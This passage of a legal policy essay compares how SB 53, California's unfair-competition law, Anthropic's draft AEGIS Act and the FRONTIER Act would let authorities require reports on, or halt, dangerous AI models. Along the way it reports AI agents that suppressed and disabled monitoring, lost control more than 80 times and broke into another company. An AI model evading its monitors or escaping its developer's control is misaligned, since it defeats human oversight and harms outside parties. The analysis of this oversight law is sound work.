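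The word "unfair" in California's Unfair Competition Law is much vaguer than anything in SB 53. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's supreme court found the lower courts' definitions of the word too "amorphous" to guide courts and businesses. It set a stricter test for disputes between competitors but left open what the word means in other cases, and the state's appeals courts still disagree about that.

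OpenAI could try to use the figures as a defense, but the argument would probably fail. *Cel-Tech* also held that a court can't use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. OpenAI could point out that legislators considered a loss of control in which nobody is hurt and decided that a developer didn't have to report it. But leaving something out of a reporting duty doesn't clearly permit it, and SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties in place.

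The state's penalties are much smaller under the older law, at up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents in the complaint were one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high, at $1,250 a violation, because the company had sent out so many misleading materials. SB 53 also leaves the count unclear for its $1 million limit, so an overdue report might be one violation or one for each day. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by making each day a separate violation.

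Bonta also wants a court order that changes how OpenAI works, which could matter more than the fines. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the company to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to "single out" his company over a problem that every major lab has identified. This is a common complaint about arbitrary enforcement, and no threshold could prevent it. Bonta can reasonably reply that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times.

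A missed incident report under SB 53 might still support the first claim, because a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice. According to the Associated Press article, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is much closer than the Hugging Face attack to deceiving a developer in order to, in SB 53's words, "subvert the controls or monitoring". The state would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and that OpenAI had failed to file a report on time. Those reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it filed one.

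As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have announced an enforcement action under SB 53 or challenged its definitions in court. Press accounts of California's complaint against OpenAI, including the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), don't mention the law. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers only to monitoring the industry's compliance with "California laws" in general. New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect. The closest court challenge is to a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued over that law in December 2025, arguing, among other things, that it is too vague.

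Other states have gone further than California without relying on numerical thresholds. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* describes eight lawsuits under state consumer protection laws. Some of the suits cite the Hugging Face attack. Arkansas is asking a court to halt the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards.

### When a number limits the government

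In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal law, the AEGIS Act, among members of Congress. The draft borrows California's figures but uses them to limit when the government could block a model. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

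Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to assess or report a harm below the threshold, and officials can use other laws to address it. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge couldn't halt a model over such a harm. The court would have no power to act on the toxic agent in the previous section, which has an even chance of killing exactly 40 people, however certain the evidence was.

Uncertainty about the figures helps the company when the government asks a court to halt a model, because the government has to prove its case. A company that isn't sure whether 51 people are seriously injured can file a report to be safe, but a judge can't halt a model on that basis. Suppose a model is exploiting a software flaw at 400 companies, at a cost of $3 million each. Commerce asks for an order on a Friday night, and the company answers that these are 400 separate incidents of $3 million rather than one of $1.2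 billion. If the final draft used California's wording, the company could raise any question that California left open as a defense, even though the hearing would be urgent.

There is still good reason to limit the power to halt models, because an administration could otherwise use it against a company for political reasons. In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, four months after the Pentagon had banned the company. Using the power politically is harder if a judge insists on evidence of a very large danger.

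The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the draft gets this balance wrong in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model at once and argue about it in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also objects to the figures, writing that the Hugging Face attack falls below them even though any reasonable person would want it reported.

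Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had answered critics of the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said that Anthropic had taken the figures directly from California law, and that they don't excuse companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. He accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

The figures' origin in California law does little to justify them. The state chose them for a law about disclosure and gave no reason for the casualty figure of 50, and the reasons for requiring a report differ from the reasons for letting a court stop a company's work. Cimino's claim about other tools is also hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by any other agency. He may have meant powers such as export controls, which he mentions elsewhere in the statement, but those are a poor substitute for an order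 to stop.

Cimino has a better reply on reporting. He says the draft would require a report whenever a model breaks out of its test environment and gains access to outside systems. If he is right, the draft would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and Mowshowitz's objection applies only to the power to halt a model.

Cimino compares that power to the government's powers over urgent dangers under the workplace safety and chemical safety laws. Both let officials go to court quickly, but neither has a casualty threshold. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a judge can act on a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause "death or serious physical harm" to even one worker. The Act also usefully defines a danger as urgent if the harm could happen before ordinary enforcement could prevent it.

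### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would use the same figures but give the government more power. Its definition of catastrophic risk nearly matches California's, but it adds cyber weapons to the list and replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that "is not publicly available". It also keeps the terms "serious injury" and "single incident" without defining them, so it has the same counting problems as California's law.

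The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model without going to a judge first, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

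| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | The same |
| Urgency | "Present or impending" risk | "Imminent" risk |
| Report if an agent breaks into another company | Yes, for any loss of control | Yes, according to Cimino |

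The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk can be present even if the disaster is years away. A model on sale today that has a material chance of contributing to a massacre in two years arguably poses a present risk. On this literal reading, the Secretary could halt almost any model that met the definition of catastrophic risk, and the figure of 50 would be nearly the only limit. A company would reply that "imminent" must add something, and that Congress would be unlikely to write emergency powers for a disaster two years away.

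Fair notice is a small problem here, because the Secretary has to tell the company what to stop before she can punish it for continuing. The larger problem is that she could use the power arbitrarily. The bill requires her to explain her finding in writing and to apply any methods she has published for assessing the danger. This partly answers the question in *Johnson* about how to estimate a risk, but she could avoid the second requirement by publishing no methods.

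The figures would limit private evaluators even less. The bill would license these evaluators to assess the largest developers, and they would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of "probability and magnitude". Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths. That is 100 expected deaths, or about $1 billion at the usual $10 million per death. If its developer expects $20 billion in benefits, the model passes easily on this calculation. Another evaluator using the same definition of catastrophe might think that no commercial benefit justifies such a risk.

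*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, contrasts what the government would learn under the bill with what it could do. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, so the author reads the bill as requiring a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of a test environment. The power to halt a model still depends on the large figures. This division seems sensible, since an unnecessary halt could cost a company billions, while an unnecessary report only means some paperwork.

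Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Neither is close to becoming law. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In mid-September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, but it is unclear whether the hearing took place. As of November 5, Baker Botts still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft.

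Both federal proposals would override parts of the state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets, but their bill would preserve state laws of general application, such as rules against unfair business practices. State attorneys general could no longer use the laws that have casualty thresholds, but they could still sue under these general laws.
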